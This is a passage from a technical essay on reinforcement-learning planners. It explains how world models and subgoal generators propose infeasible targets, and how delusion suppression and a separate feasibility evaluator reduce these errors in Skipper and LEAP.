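Such a method moves predictions away from implausible states, so it cannot correct one that is wrong but plausible, such as a prediction that puts the agent slightly too far along a corridor. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test whether their corrections help an agent plan, and with reductions this small I expect little benefit on long tasks.

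### Training on the planner's own mistakes

World models often learn from expert demonstrations, but a planner tries any actions that seem to lead to the goal, including many no expert would take. The model then has to predict states that are not in its training data.

Zhao and colleagues credit Erik Talvitie with identifying, in 2014, the mismatch between the experienced states that a model learns from and the generated states that an agent later uses. In 2017 Talvitie trained models to correct themselves after an error. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that the agent has moved two cells, the model can train on that wrong state as the input and the real next state as the target. Later predictions can then return to the real path instead of drifting further from it.

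*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tests two repairs for *gradient-based* planners. Such a planner starts with a single plan, where CEM samples many. It calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted distance to the goal, then adjusts all the actions to reduce that distance. This is much faster than CEM, but it works badly if the predicted distance changes erratically with the actions, because the planner can get stuck at a poor plan that no small change improves.

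The first repair, *online world modelling*, runs the planner's proposed actions in a simulator and trains the model on the resulting transitions. The second, *adversarial world modelling*, needs no simulator. It takes a recorded transition, changes the latent state and the action by a limited amount in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to still predict the original next state. This makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

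The table gives success rates for a gradient-based planner that adjusts the actions with Adam, a standard optimiser. PushT is the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place.

| World model | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one plan | 54% | 24% | 10% |
| Online, one plan | 52% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial, one plan | 82% | 70% | 34% |
| Original, with replanning | 76% | 68% | 80% |
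| Online, with replanning | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Adversarial, with replanning | 92% | 94% | 94% |

Training on the planner's own trajectories helped clearly in only one of these comparisons, PointMaze with replanning. With CEM and a single plan, the same training raised success in PushT from 78% to 90% but lowered it in PointMaze from 90% to 62%. Adversarial training improved the gradient-based planner in all six comparisons. With replanning, this planner matched or beat CEM on the original model (92%, 90% and 82% success) in about a tenth of the computing time.

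Coverage alone does not easily explain the results in PushT. The original model made larger errors on the planner's trajectories than on expert ones, and both repairs removed this difference. Yet only the adversarial repair led to more successful plans with the gradient-based planner. Parthasarathy and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the predicted distance to the goal vary more smoothly with the actions, which probably explains much of the improvement. Adversarial training does widen the range of inputs the model trains on, which could be called better coverage, but it adds no newly observed transitions and so differs from the repair that Hansen and Wang propose.

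### Can better data prevent hallucinated targets?

Zhao and colleagues argue that any generator able to generalise will inevitably hallucinate. They say that fixing generators case by case has an "unbreakable glass ceiling" and that such fixes transfer poorly between kinds of agent. They prefer to leave the generator alone and train a separate feasibility evaluator to reject bad targets.

Their evidence for a ceiling is indirect. They cite earlier work on hallucination, including Aithal and colleagues, and their own generator still proposed impossible states after 1.5 million training steps. But it was trained on only 50 layouts, and they did not keep adding layouts to see whether the rate of impossible states levelled off above zero.

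Hansen and Wang have direct evidence that better data reduce hallucination, and the improvement on unseen tasks is large. But the word "preventable" in their title overstates their results, because none of their repairs eliminated the errors. They also tested only one fairly small model in simulation, without the sensor noise and hidden information that a real robot faces.

The two sides also study different components. Hansen and Wang's model predicts what follows an action, so it can learn about a wall from data in which the agent pushes against it and stays where it is. Skipper's generator proposes a distant state without specifying any actions, and none of its training pairs shows that the wall cell is impossible. More layouts might teach it that agents never appear inside walls, but it would have to infer this from the absence of such states in the data.

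For temporarily infeasible targets, broader data can even make the problem worse, as happened when Skipper's generator also learned from states in other episodes. Here the generator lacks information about which states can follow which, and adding more states does not provide it.

I think the evidence favours repairing the data where possible, but not relying on that alone. Hansen and Wang needed 50 trajectories from each new environment, and an agent that enters one for the first time has none. Their warning signals might help there because the signals need no labels, but Hansen and Wang used them to choose what data to collect, not to reject targets during planning.

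## False shortcuts and training on imagined targets

An impossible state from the generator does no harm if the distance estimator estimates that it is unreachable. Often, however, the estimator makes the impossible state look closer than any real one. The estimator's training data causes this error.

### Distances to states that never occurred

The estimator learns from relabelled experience. Skipper copies each recorded transition four times and gives every copy a new target, drawn at random from the same episode, so all the targets in the training data are states that the agent visited. The data contain no correct answer for the wall cell in the small grid, but the network still outputs a number based on how it generalises from similar pictures. Because the wall cell looks much like the open cells around it, the network may well output a short distance.

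Failed attempts do not correct the estimator's guess. Suppose the agent sets out for the wall cell 100 times and gets stuck every time. Relabelling replaces the wall cell with cells that the agent did reach, so the estimator trains only on successful trips. The goal-conditioned policy has never trained on the wall cell either, so its behaviour when given that goal is also a guess, and in a grid with lava the agent may walk into it.

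If the estimate is too low, the target looks like a shortcut and the planner pursues it. An estimate that is too high does no harm, because the planner ignores the target. An estimator can therefore mislead the planner even if its errors average to zero.

### How Skipper builds its map

Skipper calls the subgoals on its map *checkpoints*. *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes the generator as imagining future states without regard to whether or how the agent could reach them. Skipper relies entirely on its distance estimates to judge reachability.

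The generator's 32 proposals are enough to cover most of a 12-by-12 grid. Skipper uses *k-medoids*, a method for dividing items into *k* groups, to choose which 12 to keep. The method starts with *k* random items as centres and assigns every other item to its nearest centre. Within each group, the item with the smallest total distance to the others becomes the new centre. The method repeats these two steps until the centres stop changing. Skipper then keeps only the centres, which always include the final goal.

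K-medoids always uses one of the original checkpoints as a group's centre. The better-known k-means method would average the checkpoints in each group, and an average of real states may not be a real state. Skipper also generalised better and more consistently when it generated 32 checkpoints and pruned them to 12 than when it generated only 12. It performed well with any number of final checkpoints above six, but Zhao expects performance to drop if there are too many, since each one can add planning errors.

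The researchers chose the eight-step limit on connections by comparing the true distances between many pairs of states with how often the policy failed to get from one to the other. Failures were rare at short distances but rose steeply above nine steps. A separate network recognises states that end the episode, such as lava cells, and Skipper removes all connections leading out of them. This prevents routes through lava, but it does not help with a patch of floor surrounded by lava.

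In value iteration, all values start at zero, and each of the five rounds applies this rule to every checkpoint:

value of a checkpoint = the highest, over its connections, of (reward on the way + discount for the journey × value of the next checkpoint)

In the small grid, with a discount factor of 0.9, the first round gives the door a value of 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and the wall cell a value of 0.9², or 0.81. The second round carries these values back to the start, where the wall cell gives the higher value. Five rounds can carry the goal's value back across five connections, so a plan can be up to 40 steps long.

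The rule uses a discount for each journey, but the estimator outputs probabilities for 16 different journey lengths, measured in steps. Skipper converts each length into a discount before averaging, because converting the average length would give the wrong answer. Suppose the discount is 0.9 per step, and a journey takes two steps half the time and 14 steps the other half. The average length is eight steps, which gives a discount of 0.9⁸, or 0.43, but the average discount is ½(0.9² + 0.9¹⁴), or 0.52.

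The time limit for reaching a checkpoint equals the maximum length of a connection, so a timeout means the agent failed to make a journey that should have fitted within the limit.

### A 17-step journey in 2.2 steps

In one run described in the Skipper paper, the generator proposed a checkpoint that did not exist, and the estimator placed it very close to every other state. The planner could then use it as a shortcut between any two places. The goal was at least 17 steps away, but the plan through this checkpoint had an estimated length of 2.2 steps.

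A route through one checkpoint has two connections, and the shortest possible connection is one step. The estimate of 2.2 was therefore almost as low as it could be. With Skipper's discount factor of 0.99, the two journeys compare as follows:

- 17 steps: 0.99¹⁷ = 0.84
- 2.2 steps: 0.99²·² = 0.98

The planner picks the route with the highest value, so even a small difference makes it pick the false one. It would also have picked a false route of 16 steps over the real one.

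If the agent survives and ends up no further from the goal, one failed pursuit wastes eight steps, which multiplies the value of what follows by 0.99⁸, or 0.92. Repeating the mistake is a greater danger. Ten failures in a row would take 80 steps and reduce the value to 0.45 of what it was, and a single step into lava would reduce the value to zero.

### Why pruning can keep a false checkpoint

The paper does not trace how this checkpoint survived the pruning steps, but the algorithm suggests an explanation.

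K-medoids selects items that are close to the rest of their group. If a group contains four real checkpoints along a corridor, at positions 0, 3, 6 and 9, and a false one with an estimated distance of 1 from each, k-medoids will select the false one.

| Checkpoint | Total distance to the others |
|---|---|
| Position 0 | 19 |
| Position 3 | 13 |
| Position 6 | 13 |
| Position 9 | 19 |
| False checkpoint | 4 |

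The false checkpoint becomes the centre and the four real ones disappear from the map. If the false checkpoint seems close to everything, it will also take members from other groups. Those groups' centres will have few members or none, so they will stay near their random starting positions. The pruning is supposed to spread the checkpoints evenly, but one false checkpoint could undo much of that.

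Skipper's use of k-medoids makes this more likely. K-medoids needs a single distance for each pair, so Skipper takes the smaller of the two directional estimates. An underestimate in either direction is then enough to make a checkpoint look central. The same rule can favour temporarily infeasible targets. If the agent has just picked up a sword, it cannot return to its previous state, but k-medoids would still count the distance between the two states as one because the forward move took one step. The planner uses a separate estimate for each direction, so it may still avoid the mistake.

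The eight-step limit does not help either, because it removes only long connections and the false ones appear short. Skipper deletes the real 17-step connection from start to goal and keeps the two false connections of about one step each. Keeping the real connection would not have changed the plan, since the planner would still have chosen the false route, at 2.2 steps. But without it, any real route needs at least three connections, and the pruning must keep the checkpoints that link them.

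The later version of Skipper in Zhao's thesis also removes duplicate checkpoints and those that the agent apparently cannot reach. The reachability check uses the same kind of estimate, so it would keep a false checkpoint that seems one step away.

### LEAP's search for a single chain

LEAP searches directly for a chain of subgoals, without a map (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019, *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*). Its tasks used camera images as input and included steering through a room with a U-shaped wall and moving a puck with a robot arm. Each attempt lasted 100 steps, which LEAP divided into four stretches of 25 with three subgoals between them.

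Unlike Skipper's estimator, LEAP's takes a state, a target and a number of steps, and predicts how far from the target the policy will still be after those steps. A prediction of zero means that the policy reaches the target. For a chain of three subgoals, LEAP makes four such predictions, one for each link from the starting state through the subgoals to the final goal, and scores the chain by the largest predicted distance.

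Suppose one chain has predicted misses of 0, 0, 0 and 3, and another has 1, 1, 1 and 1. Adding the misses favours the first chain (3 against 4), although its last link fails badly. Taking the largest miss favours the second (1 against 3). Nasiriany and colleagues found that the largest miss worked better than the sum, which makes sense because the agent has to complete every link.

Nasiriany and colleagues point out that the predictions are only reasonable for targets that resemble the training states. This is a serious problem when the subgoals are images. Three images of 64 by 64 pixels contain more than 10,000 numbers, and almost all combinations of those numbers look like noise. When the researchers let the planner search over pixels directly, it found images that had excellent scores but showed no possible state.

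LEAP therefore searches over latent states. It uses a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and turn the code back into an image. The code has 16 numbers, so a chain of three subgoals has only 48. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve around zero, which means that codes far from zero are unlikely to stand for real images. LEAP adds a penalty for such codes:

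score = largest predicted miss + λ × ½(|*z*₁|² + |*z*₂|² + |*z*₃|²)

Here |*z*|² is the squared distance of a subgoal's code from zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, the search can reach meaningless codes. If it is too large, the codes are plausible but the links become harder for the policy to complete. CEM looks for the lowest score by sampling 1,000 chains and keeping the best 5% in each of 15 rounds.

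In the original experiments, LEAP clearly outperformed earlier methods on both image tasks. In a third task, it was the only method tested that got a four-legged robot around a long wall. The estimator had generally learned that walls are impassable. Planning over codes did far better than planning over pixels.

But the penalty only measures whether a code is typical of the training images. It doesn't depend on the current state, so it can't detect a temporarily infeasible target. It also doesn't measure whether a typical image belongs to the current map. This gap matters little if the agent always acts in the same room, as in LEAP, but much more if every episode has a different layout.

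When LEAP was adapted to the Skipper paper's lava grids, its autoencoder could not handle even a few layouts. Adding Skipper's split between the map and the agent's position did not fix the planning, and the search still almost always returned plans with impossible subgoals. Both the generator and the distance estimator were eventually replaced with Skipper's, so the paper's results for "LEAP" concern LEAP's search method with Skipper's components.

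An impossible subgoal can lead the agent astray even if the agent never pursues it. Suppose the search in the small grid returns a chain of two subgoals, the cell just left of the wall in the top row and then the wall cell. The first subgoal can be reached in two moves, so a check on it alone would find nothing wrong. But the search chose it only because it is next to the wall cell. When the agent gets there, it is 12 moves from the exit, as far as when it was two moves down the correct route, but it now has to find that route from scratch.

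A larger search does not solve the problem. The adapted LEAP sampled 128 chains in each of five rounds, and searching more brought no significant improvement. In later experiments, Zhao and colleagues still raised this to 512 chains in ten rounds, but they limited each chain to three subgoals because longer chains were worse.

### Training on imagined targets

The Skipper paper proposes a repair called *delusion suppression*, which trains the distance estimator on the generator's own proposals. It adds these steps to ordinary training:

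1. Take a batch of recorded transitions.
2. For each one, have the generator propose a checkpoint for the current map.
3. Replace the relabelled target with this checkpoint.
4. Compute the estimator's loss (its training error) on the new batch, multiply it by 0.25, and add it to the usual loss.

The factor of 0.25 keeps training stable. The usual loss stays at full weight, so the estimator still learns from targets the agent reached.

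No one has to mark which proposals are impossible, because the ordinary rule for learning distances sorts them out. After each transition, the estimate for the old state moves towards one of three values:

- 1, if the new state is the target;
- infinity, if the episode has ended anywhere else;
- 1 + the estimate for the new state, in all other cases.

The first case ties the estimates to actual distances. A state one move from the target gets an estimate of 1, the state before it gets 2, and so on. If the target does not exist, the first case never occurs, so every update adds a step and nothing lowers the estimate.

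Suppose cells A, B and C lie in a row with a wall after C, and the policy always moves right. All estimates start at 1.1, the highest possible estimate is 16, and each round updates every cell once.

| Round | A to C (real) | B to C (real) | Any cell to the wall cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 16 |

The estimates for C are correct after two rounds, while those for the wall cell rise by one step per round until they hit the cap.

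The argument does not depend on this layout or policy. Let *m* be the lowest estimate for an impossible target from any real state. Each update sets an estimate to at least 1 + *m*, so the lowest estimate is at least *m* + 1 after one full round and at least *m* + *n* after *n* rounds. Every estimate must therefore reach the cap, whatever the first guess. A neural network moves an estimate only part of the way to its new value at each update. If it moves a tenth of the way and all the estimates are equal, each update adds 0.1, so going from 1.1 to 16 takes 149 updates. In practice, a network also adjusts many estimates at once, so they will rise less regularly.

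The same reasoning covers temporarily infeasible targets. Once the agent holds the sword, no transition can lead to a state without it, so the estimated distance to such a target rises to the cap from every state where the agent has the sword. Before the agent picks up the sword, the estimated distance to the same target can still be short and correct.

Delusion suppression does not treat every proposal as false. Most of the generator's checkpoints are real, and their estimates converge to the true distance if the training data include arrivals at them. Pairing transitions with random targets rarely produces arrivals. On a map with 80 open cells, uniform pairing produces about one arrival per 80 transitions. The relabelled data contain far more, which is a good reason to keep them at full weight. But if the agent has never reached a real state, the estimate for that state will climb just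 as it does for an impossible one.

If an impossible checkpoint in Skipper has the same binary description as a real cell, the agent can "arrive" at the checkpoint by reaching that cell, and the estimate settles at the distance to the cell. That estimate is correct if the target stands for all states with that description, but a picture of the checkpoint would give the wrong impression of where the agent will end up.

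The generator supplies both the training examples and the checkpoints used in planning, so the estimator is trained on the kinds of mistakes the generator will make during planning. If the generator changes during training, the examples change with it. Zhao traces this idea to Talvitie's 2014 work. The thesis calls this choice of targets GENERATE and uses it to train a separate feasibility evaluator.

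### Results for Skipper and LEAP

The Skipper paper tested delusion suppression with 50 training layouts of 12 by 12 cells and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. The experiments used RandDistShift grids, so they tested the agents only against permanently infeasible targets.

With suppression, Skipper made significantly smaller errors in estimating the distances to and from impossible checkpoints. The agent almost never chose such checkpoints throughout training. Its choices came closer to the best available, and it performed better on the training layouts.

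The improvement in distances *from* impossible checkpoints is slightly surprising. No recorded transition starts in an impossible state, so suppression only trains the distances *to* one. The network may have learned features of impossible states that also helped in the other direction. For planning, the distances to impossible states matter more, because a false connection from the wall cell to the exit is useless if the agent cannot enter that cell.

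Skipper still made mistakes with better distance estimates. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced either its plans or its low-level policy with the best possible one, computed from the true map, and found that mistakes in both limited performance. Suppression can reduce mistakes in the plans, but an agent with a flawless plan can still fail on the way to a real checkpoint.

LEAP's success rate rose significantly on layouts it had not seen in training. This is stronger evidence than Skipper's improvement on familiar layouts, because the agent could not have memorised which cells were enclosed on a new map. The estimator must have learned something general about which proposals are impossible. The result also supports the paper's explanation that false shortcuts were a major reason for LEAP's poor generalisation.

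### What replanning already achieves

Skipper's main results come from agents without the optional delusion suppression. Those agents still generalised significantly better than the adapted LEAP after training on 50 layouts, so false checkpoints cannot have ruined most of their episodes. Timeouts and replanning are probably part of the reason.

*Skipper-once* builds one map at the start of the episode and chooses from the same checkpoints each time it replans. *Skipper-regen* generates new checkpoints and builds a new map each time. Skipper-regen did significantly better than Skipper-once, probably because it is less likely to get stuck with a bad map.

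Suppose half of all maps contain a false shortcut that the planner would choose. Skipper-once would then have such a map in half of its episodes, and replanning might lead it back to the same checkpoint. If the maps are independent, Skipper-regen has a 3% chance of drawing five such maps in a row. If 90% of maps contain such a shortcut, the chance is 59%, and five timeouts use 40 steps. The maps are also not fully independent, because the same generator and estimator produce all of them.

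Rebuilding takes extra computation, and it only works if the agent survives the failed attempt. The agent loses some time if a false shortcut leads into a wall, but it may not survive one that leads into lava. Suppression acts before the agent moves, so the two methods complement each other.

### Small grids and capped distances

All of this evidence comes from small grids in which the agent sees the whole map and can test exactly whether it has reached a checkpoint. A robot almost never returns to exactly the same camera image or joint angles, so it needs a tolerance for what counts as arrival. Even real targets will seem unreachable if the tolerance is too narrow, but if it is too wide, the robot can "reach" an impossible target by stopping nearby, and the estimate will never rise to the cap. When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, the estimator may also have too little information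 to determine whether a target exists.

The cap also removes the difference between distant and impossible targets. If it is 16 steps, a real state 30 steps away and a state inside a wall both get an estimate of 16. The discount for 16 steps is 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.85, whereas the correct discount for an impossible target is 0. A good target eight steps away has a discount of about 0.92, so on these numbers alone, the planner would have little reason to avoid the impossible target.

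Skipper's eight-step limit avoids this problem. It removes from the map both the impossible target and the distant one, which the policy would probably have failed to reach anyway. Skipper's estimator only has to place impossible targets more than eight steps away.

A planner without such a limit could still make the wrong choice. Suppose it adds up the estimated lengths of the links, and the real route has three links of six steps each, for a total of 18. A false route with a capped link of 16 steps into the wall and an uncorrected link of one step out totals 17. The planner would choose the false route, even though the estimator has learned everything about the wall cell that its scale can represent.

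## A separate evaluator that rejects infeasible targets

The planner in this example goes wrong because a long journey and an impossible one get the same capped number. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues add a *feasibility evaluator*, a network that estimates how likely the agent is to reach a target within a given number of steps. The planner can then reject infeasible targets before the agent pursues them.

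### An addition that leaves the agent as it is

Changing one part of a reinforcement learning agent can disrupt the training of the others. The evaluator therefore has its own network and learns from transitions the agent already records. According to Zhao and colleagues, neither the agent nor its generator needs any change, though the agent behaves differently once its planner starts rejecting targets.

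The idea comes from psychiatry. In one account of human delusions, one system in the brain forms beliefs and a second evaluates them, and a delusion is a false belief that the second system fails to reject. A planning agent's generator corresponds to the first system, but many planners have no equivalent of the second.

The evaluator takes in a state, an action and a target. To judge a target, it uses the action the agent's own policy would take to reach it, so its estimate depends on the agent's current skills. The estimates have to change as the policy improves, because a cell at the end of a narrow path through lava may be infeasible for a beginner and feasible later.

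The evaluator needs only a *match function*, which outputs 1 if a state satisfies the target and 0 if it does not, so nobody has to label targets as good or bad. In most of the experiments below, this function checks whether two states are identical.

Delusion suppression acted on Skipper's own distance estimator, so it requires a planner that has one. A separate evaluator can also work with planners that don't estimate distances, such as Dyna. In Skipper, the evaluator's estimates correct those of the built-in estimator.

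### A histogram of arrival times

The evaluator outputs 16 probabilities. The first is the probability that the agent reaches the target after exactly one step, the second after exactly two, and so on up to 15. The sixteenth is the probability that the agent takes 16 or more steps or never arrives.

Suppose the evaluator produces this histogram for a cell on the far side of some lava:

| Steps until arrival | Probability |
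|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 |
| 16 or more, or never | 0.2 |

The feasibility is 0.5 within four steps and 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.8, within eight. A single histogram covers every limit up to 15 steps, so the same design suits a planner that looks one step ahead and a planner that allows eight. The average hides the risk of failure. If the last bin counts as 16 steps, the average journey takes 6.2 steps, which is within Skipper's limit of eight even though one attempt in five fails.

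A discount comes from the same histogram. The probabilities stay where they are, and a discount replaces each number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of eight steps, the result is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2 × 0.9⁸ = 0.63

The last term contains 0.9⁸ because the agent gives up after eight steps. The sum is the average discount over the duration of the pursuit, and it should be multiplied by the value of the state where the agent actually ends up. A planner that multiplies the discount by the value of the *target* instead must count failed attempts as 0, since the agent never receives that value when it fails, and this gives 0.54.

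The difference matters most for a hallucinated target, whose probability should all be in the last bin. The first calculation gives 0.9⁸, or 0.43, and the second gives 0. Zhao specifies the second for Skipper. The evaluator should learn a discount of 0 for a hallucinated subgoal, which disconnects the subgoal from the current state on the map. This removes the false route of 17 steps, whatever length the estimator gives to the link into the wall.

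The evaluator learns with the same update as Skipper's distance estimator, applied to a whole histogram. If the agent reaches the target, all the probability goes into the first bin, and if the episode ends anywhere else, it all goes into the last. After any other transition, the new state's histogram, shifted one bin to the right, becomes the estimate for the old state.

One step before the state in the table, for example, the agent would have a 0.5 probability of arriving after four steps and a 0.3 probability of arriving after six. The remaining 0.2 stays in the last bin because there is no later bin to move it to. For an impossible target, all the probability ends up in the last bin.

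The rule uses one recorded step and then relies on the agent's current policy for the rest. The evaluator can therefore learn from transitions that the agent recorded long ago, with a worse policy or on the way to a different target.

### Three errors that more training does not fix

A correct learning rule is no help with targets that never appear in training. On their conference poster, Zhao and colleagues define delusions as false evaluations that more training cannot fix, and they name one error for each type of target:

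- *E.0* is the error of judging a reachable target infeasible. The planner gives up a good route and may turn to a riskier one.
- *E.1* is the error of judging a permanently infeasible target reachable.
- *E.2* is the error of judging a temporarily infeasible target reachable.

Ordinary hindsight relabelling can cause all three. E.1 has the same cause as Skipper's false shortcuts. Every relabelled target is a state the agent visited, so more training adds no evidence about impossible states.

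E.2 depends on which states of the episode can serve as targets. Under *future*, the target always comes after the current state, so the evaluator never trains on states the agent has left behind. *Episode* does better because it sometimes pairs a state in which the agent holds the sword with an earlier one in which its hands are empty. But an episode in which the agent picks up the sword first has no state where it holds only the shield, and an episode that begins with the sword in hand has no state where the agent lacks it.

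E.0 comes mainly from short episodes. In SwordShieldMonster, an episode lasts at most 128 steps, and lava ends many much sooner. If the agent dies after six steps, no target from that episode is more than six steps away. The evaluator then has few examples of distant targets and may classify them as infeasible. *Future* also contributes to E.0. In RandDistShift, the agent can walk back to a cell it has just left, but *future* never presents that cell as a target.

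### Adding targets from the generator and from other episodes

To fill these gaps, Zhao and colleagues add two sources of targets. The first, *generate*, is the strategy behind delusion suppression. It replaces the target of a recorded transition with a new proposal from the generator. This happens when the transition is used for training, so the proposals don't need to be stored, but the generator has to run throughout training as well as during planning.

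*Generate* deals with E.1. It also covers some temporarily infeasible targets, but only those that the generator happens to propose on the training layouts.

The second source is *pertask*, which takes targets from all episodes on the same layout. Each layout has an ID number, and the agent's memory keeps a list of the stored states with that number.

For example, *pertask* can pair a state in which the agent holds only the sword with a target, taken from another episode, in which it holds only the shield. No transition from such a state leads to the target, so the probability moves into the last bin. After many such pairs, the evaluator can learn that an agent with the sword never reaches a state without it. It needs this general pattern because it will have to judge targets on layouts it has never trained on.

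*Pertask* also reduces E.0. Suppose one episode covers the left half of a layout and another covers the right half. *Pertask* can give an agent on the far left a target cell on the far right, although no single episode contains both positions. The learning rule advances one transition at a time, so it can join the two halves if the episodes overlap somewhere.

These pairs made the generator worse because they taught it to propose states that the agent could no longer reach. They help the evaluator, which has to train on bad targets as well as ones worth proposing. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the generator on *future* data and the evaluator on a mixture.

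*Pertask* only uses targets the agent has visited, so it cannot train the evaluator on impossible states. It still reduced E.1 errors in some experiments, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to more varied training data.

### How much of each

The standard mixture starts with two thirds *episode* and one third *pertask*. Each pair then has a one in four chance of receiving a generated target instead. The final shares are 50% *episode* (¾ × ⅔), 25% *pertask* (¾ × ⅓) and 25% *generate*. Zhao and colleagues compare this mixture with two simpler ones, an even split of *episode* and *generate* and an even split of *episode* and *pertask*.

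*Episode* supplies at least half of the training pairs in each case because the amount of training is fixed. Each pair with a distant or impossible target replaces one with a nearby, reachable target, and the planner depends most on accurate estimates for nearby targets.

An earlier version of the study gives the clearest evidence for this trade-off. There, Zhao and colleagues had no separate evaluator and trained Skipper's own estimator on one source at a time, in SwordShieldMonster:

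- With *pertask* alone, the estimates were good at long distances but poor at short ones, and the agent performed worst of all on unseen layouts.
- With *generate* alone, the estimator judged impossible targets accurately, but its estimates for reachable targets were so bad that the agent performed poorly too.
- With *episode* alone, the estimates for nearby reachable targets were good, but the agent often pursued hallucinated ones.

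All three mixtures did significantly better than any single source.

The shares are a poor guide to how many infeasible targets the evaluator trains on. About 3% of the generator's proposals in this grid are permanently infeasible, so if *generate* supplies a quarter of the pairs, less than 1% of all pairs show an impossible state. If the agent visits the four classes of state equally often, about 44% of the *pertask* pairs are infeasible, which is 11% of all pairs in the standard mixture. The evaluator therefore trains far more on earlier states that the agent can no longer reach than on states that do not exist.

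### Skipper and LEAP with the evaluator

Four experiments test the evaluator by running Skipper and LEAP on both SwordShieldMonster and RandDistShift. In each of 20 runs, the agent trained on 50 layouts for 1.5 million steps. The tests then used 20 new layouts at each of four lava probabilities (0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55), or 80 episodes in total. These probabilities average 0.4, the same as in training, but half of the test layouts are harder than a typical training layout. The agent always started at the edge furthest from its goal, and in SwordShieldMonster it started out carrying nothing.

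In SwordShieldMonster, the evaluator significantly reduced Skipper's estimation errors for both types of hallucinated target. Skipper chose such targets significantly less often and succeeded more often on unseen layouts. Skipper rebuilt its whole map every time it replanned, with or without the evaluator, so this gain is in addition to any from replanning. With the evaluator, LEAP's chains also contained fewer hallucinated subgoals, and LEAP did better on unseen layouts.

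| Agent and grid | Hallucinated targets present | Best mixture on unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper, SwordShieldMonster | Permanent and temporary | *Episode* and *pertask* |
| LEAP, SwordShieldMonster (8 by 8) | Permanent and temporary | *Episode* and *generate* |
| Skipper, RandDistShift | Permanent only | *Episode* and *generate* |
| LEAP, RandDistShift | Permanent only | Very similar to Skipper |

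Three of the four results fit the purpose of each source. Temporarily infeasible targets are Skipper's main problem in SwordShieldMonster, and *pertask* is the source that covers them. They do not occur in RandDistShift, where the only hallucinated targets are the kind *generate* covers, so a mixture without *generate* does not train on them at all. Within each grid, Skipper's errors on each type of target also fell as the share of the matching source rose.

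LEAP in SwordShieldMonster is the exception. Its chains contained the fewest temporarily infeasible subgoals with the two mixtures that include *pertask*, but it performed best with the mixture that leaves *pertask* out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that *generate* gave LEAP the most accurate estimates between reachable subgoals. This is possible because about 92% of the generator's proposals are reachable, so *generate* also provides plenty of practice on reachable targets. In Skipper, however, *generate* seemed to make the estimates for reachable targets worse. The best mixture evidently depends on the planner as well as the environment, and nobody has a rule that predicts it. Zhao and colleagues use the three-part mixture by default because they do not want to assume that a designer knows whether the environment contains steps the agent cannot undo.

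The LEAP result also suggests that rejecting targets was only part of why the agents improved. Better distance estimates for reachable targets help a planner even if it rejects nothing, and in Skipper, too, *pertask* improved the estimates for distant reachable targets. An experiment could separate the two effects by using the evaluator only to reject targets and keeping the original agent's estimates for all other distances.

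It is also unclear how much the separate network contributes. In the earlier version of the study, Skipper improved when its own estimator trained on the same mixtures, so the training pairs may account for most of the benefit in a planner that already estimates distances. The separate network is easier to justify in planners that have no such estimator, or whose networks a designer does not want to modify.

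The evaluator's benefit depended on the planner. In RandDistShift, Skipper already performed well without it, so it had less to gain. A Skipper map offers other checkpoints if one is bad, whereas a single bad subgoal makes a LEAP chain fail. LEAP gained significantly more in RandDistShift than in SwordShieldMonster, the harder grid. There it had to collect two items and reach the monster with at most three subgoals, so hallucinated targets were perhaps only one of its difficulties.

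### What the planner does after a rejection

In Skipper, a rejected checkpoint loses its connection from the current state, and the planner uses the other checkpoints. In LEAP, a chain that contains a rejected subgoal gets a very bad score, and the search moves on to other chains. If too few good targets remain, the agent can generate new ones or explore at random.

Replacing rejected targets takes little extra computation if most of the generator's proposals are feasible. With a perfect evaluator and a hallucination rate of 8%, the generator would need an average of 1.09 proposals for each accepted target, or about 9% more work. At a rate of 80%, it would need five. The evaluator also adds one pass through its network for each pair of a state and a target. The network has only three layers in these experiments, but a larger one that processes camera images would need more computation.

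Random exploration after a rejection can also be dangerous. On a layout where 40% of the cells are lava, a few random moves may put the agent at more risk than pursuing the rejected target would have.

The evaluator will also reject some reachable targets. Suppose it rejects 90% of hallucinated targets and 10% of reachable ones. Of 64 proposals, about five are hallucinated and 59 are reachable. The evaluator rejects four or five of the hallucinated targets and about six of the reachable ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. Skipper still benefits, because the share of hallucinated targets falls from 8% to about 1%, and the 53 reachable targets that remain are plenty. But the small grid has only one door. If the evaluator rejects the door as a target, the agent's map has no route to the exit, and the agent would have been better off with a few hallucinated targets on the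 map.

### Deciding when the agent has arrived

In the first four experiments, the agent counts as reaching a target only if it is in exactly that state. Two other experiments also accept arrival within one step of the target. This is closer to the rule in many planners for continuous spaces, which allow a small neighbourhood around each waypoint.

The agents did not perform well enough with these targets, so Zhao and colleagues collected the data with random moves and tested only the evaluator's estimates. With *generate* and *pertask*, the evaluator made significantly smaller errors for all three types of target in SwordShieldMonster, and the results in RandDistShift were similar. The histogram and the learning rule therefore work for sets of states, but whether they lead to better plans with such sets is still untested.

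These two experiments could not reveal errors in the match function, because the evaluator and the program that computed the correct answers both used it. If the function is too loose, both will wrongly count the agent as having reached its target.

In the small grid, a tolerance of one step makes the wall cell a feasible target. The agent walks two cells to the right and stands next to the wall, and the match function outputs 1. The evaluator correctly learns a probability of 1 for arrival after two steps, because the set of matching cells is feasible as long as it contains one real cell. However, the planner treats the target as the wall cell itself, which is three moves from the exit, when the agent is really 12 moves away. The plan passes the feasibility check and then fails just as it did without one, and more training only increases the evaluator's confidence.

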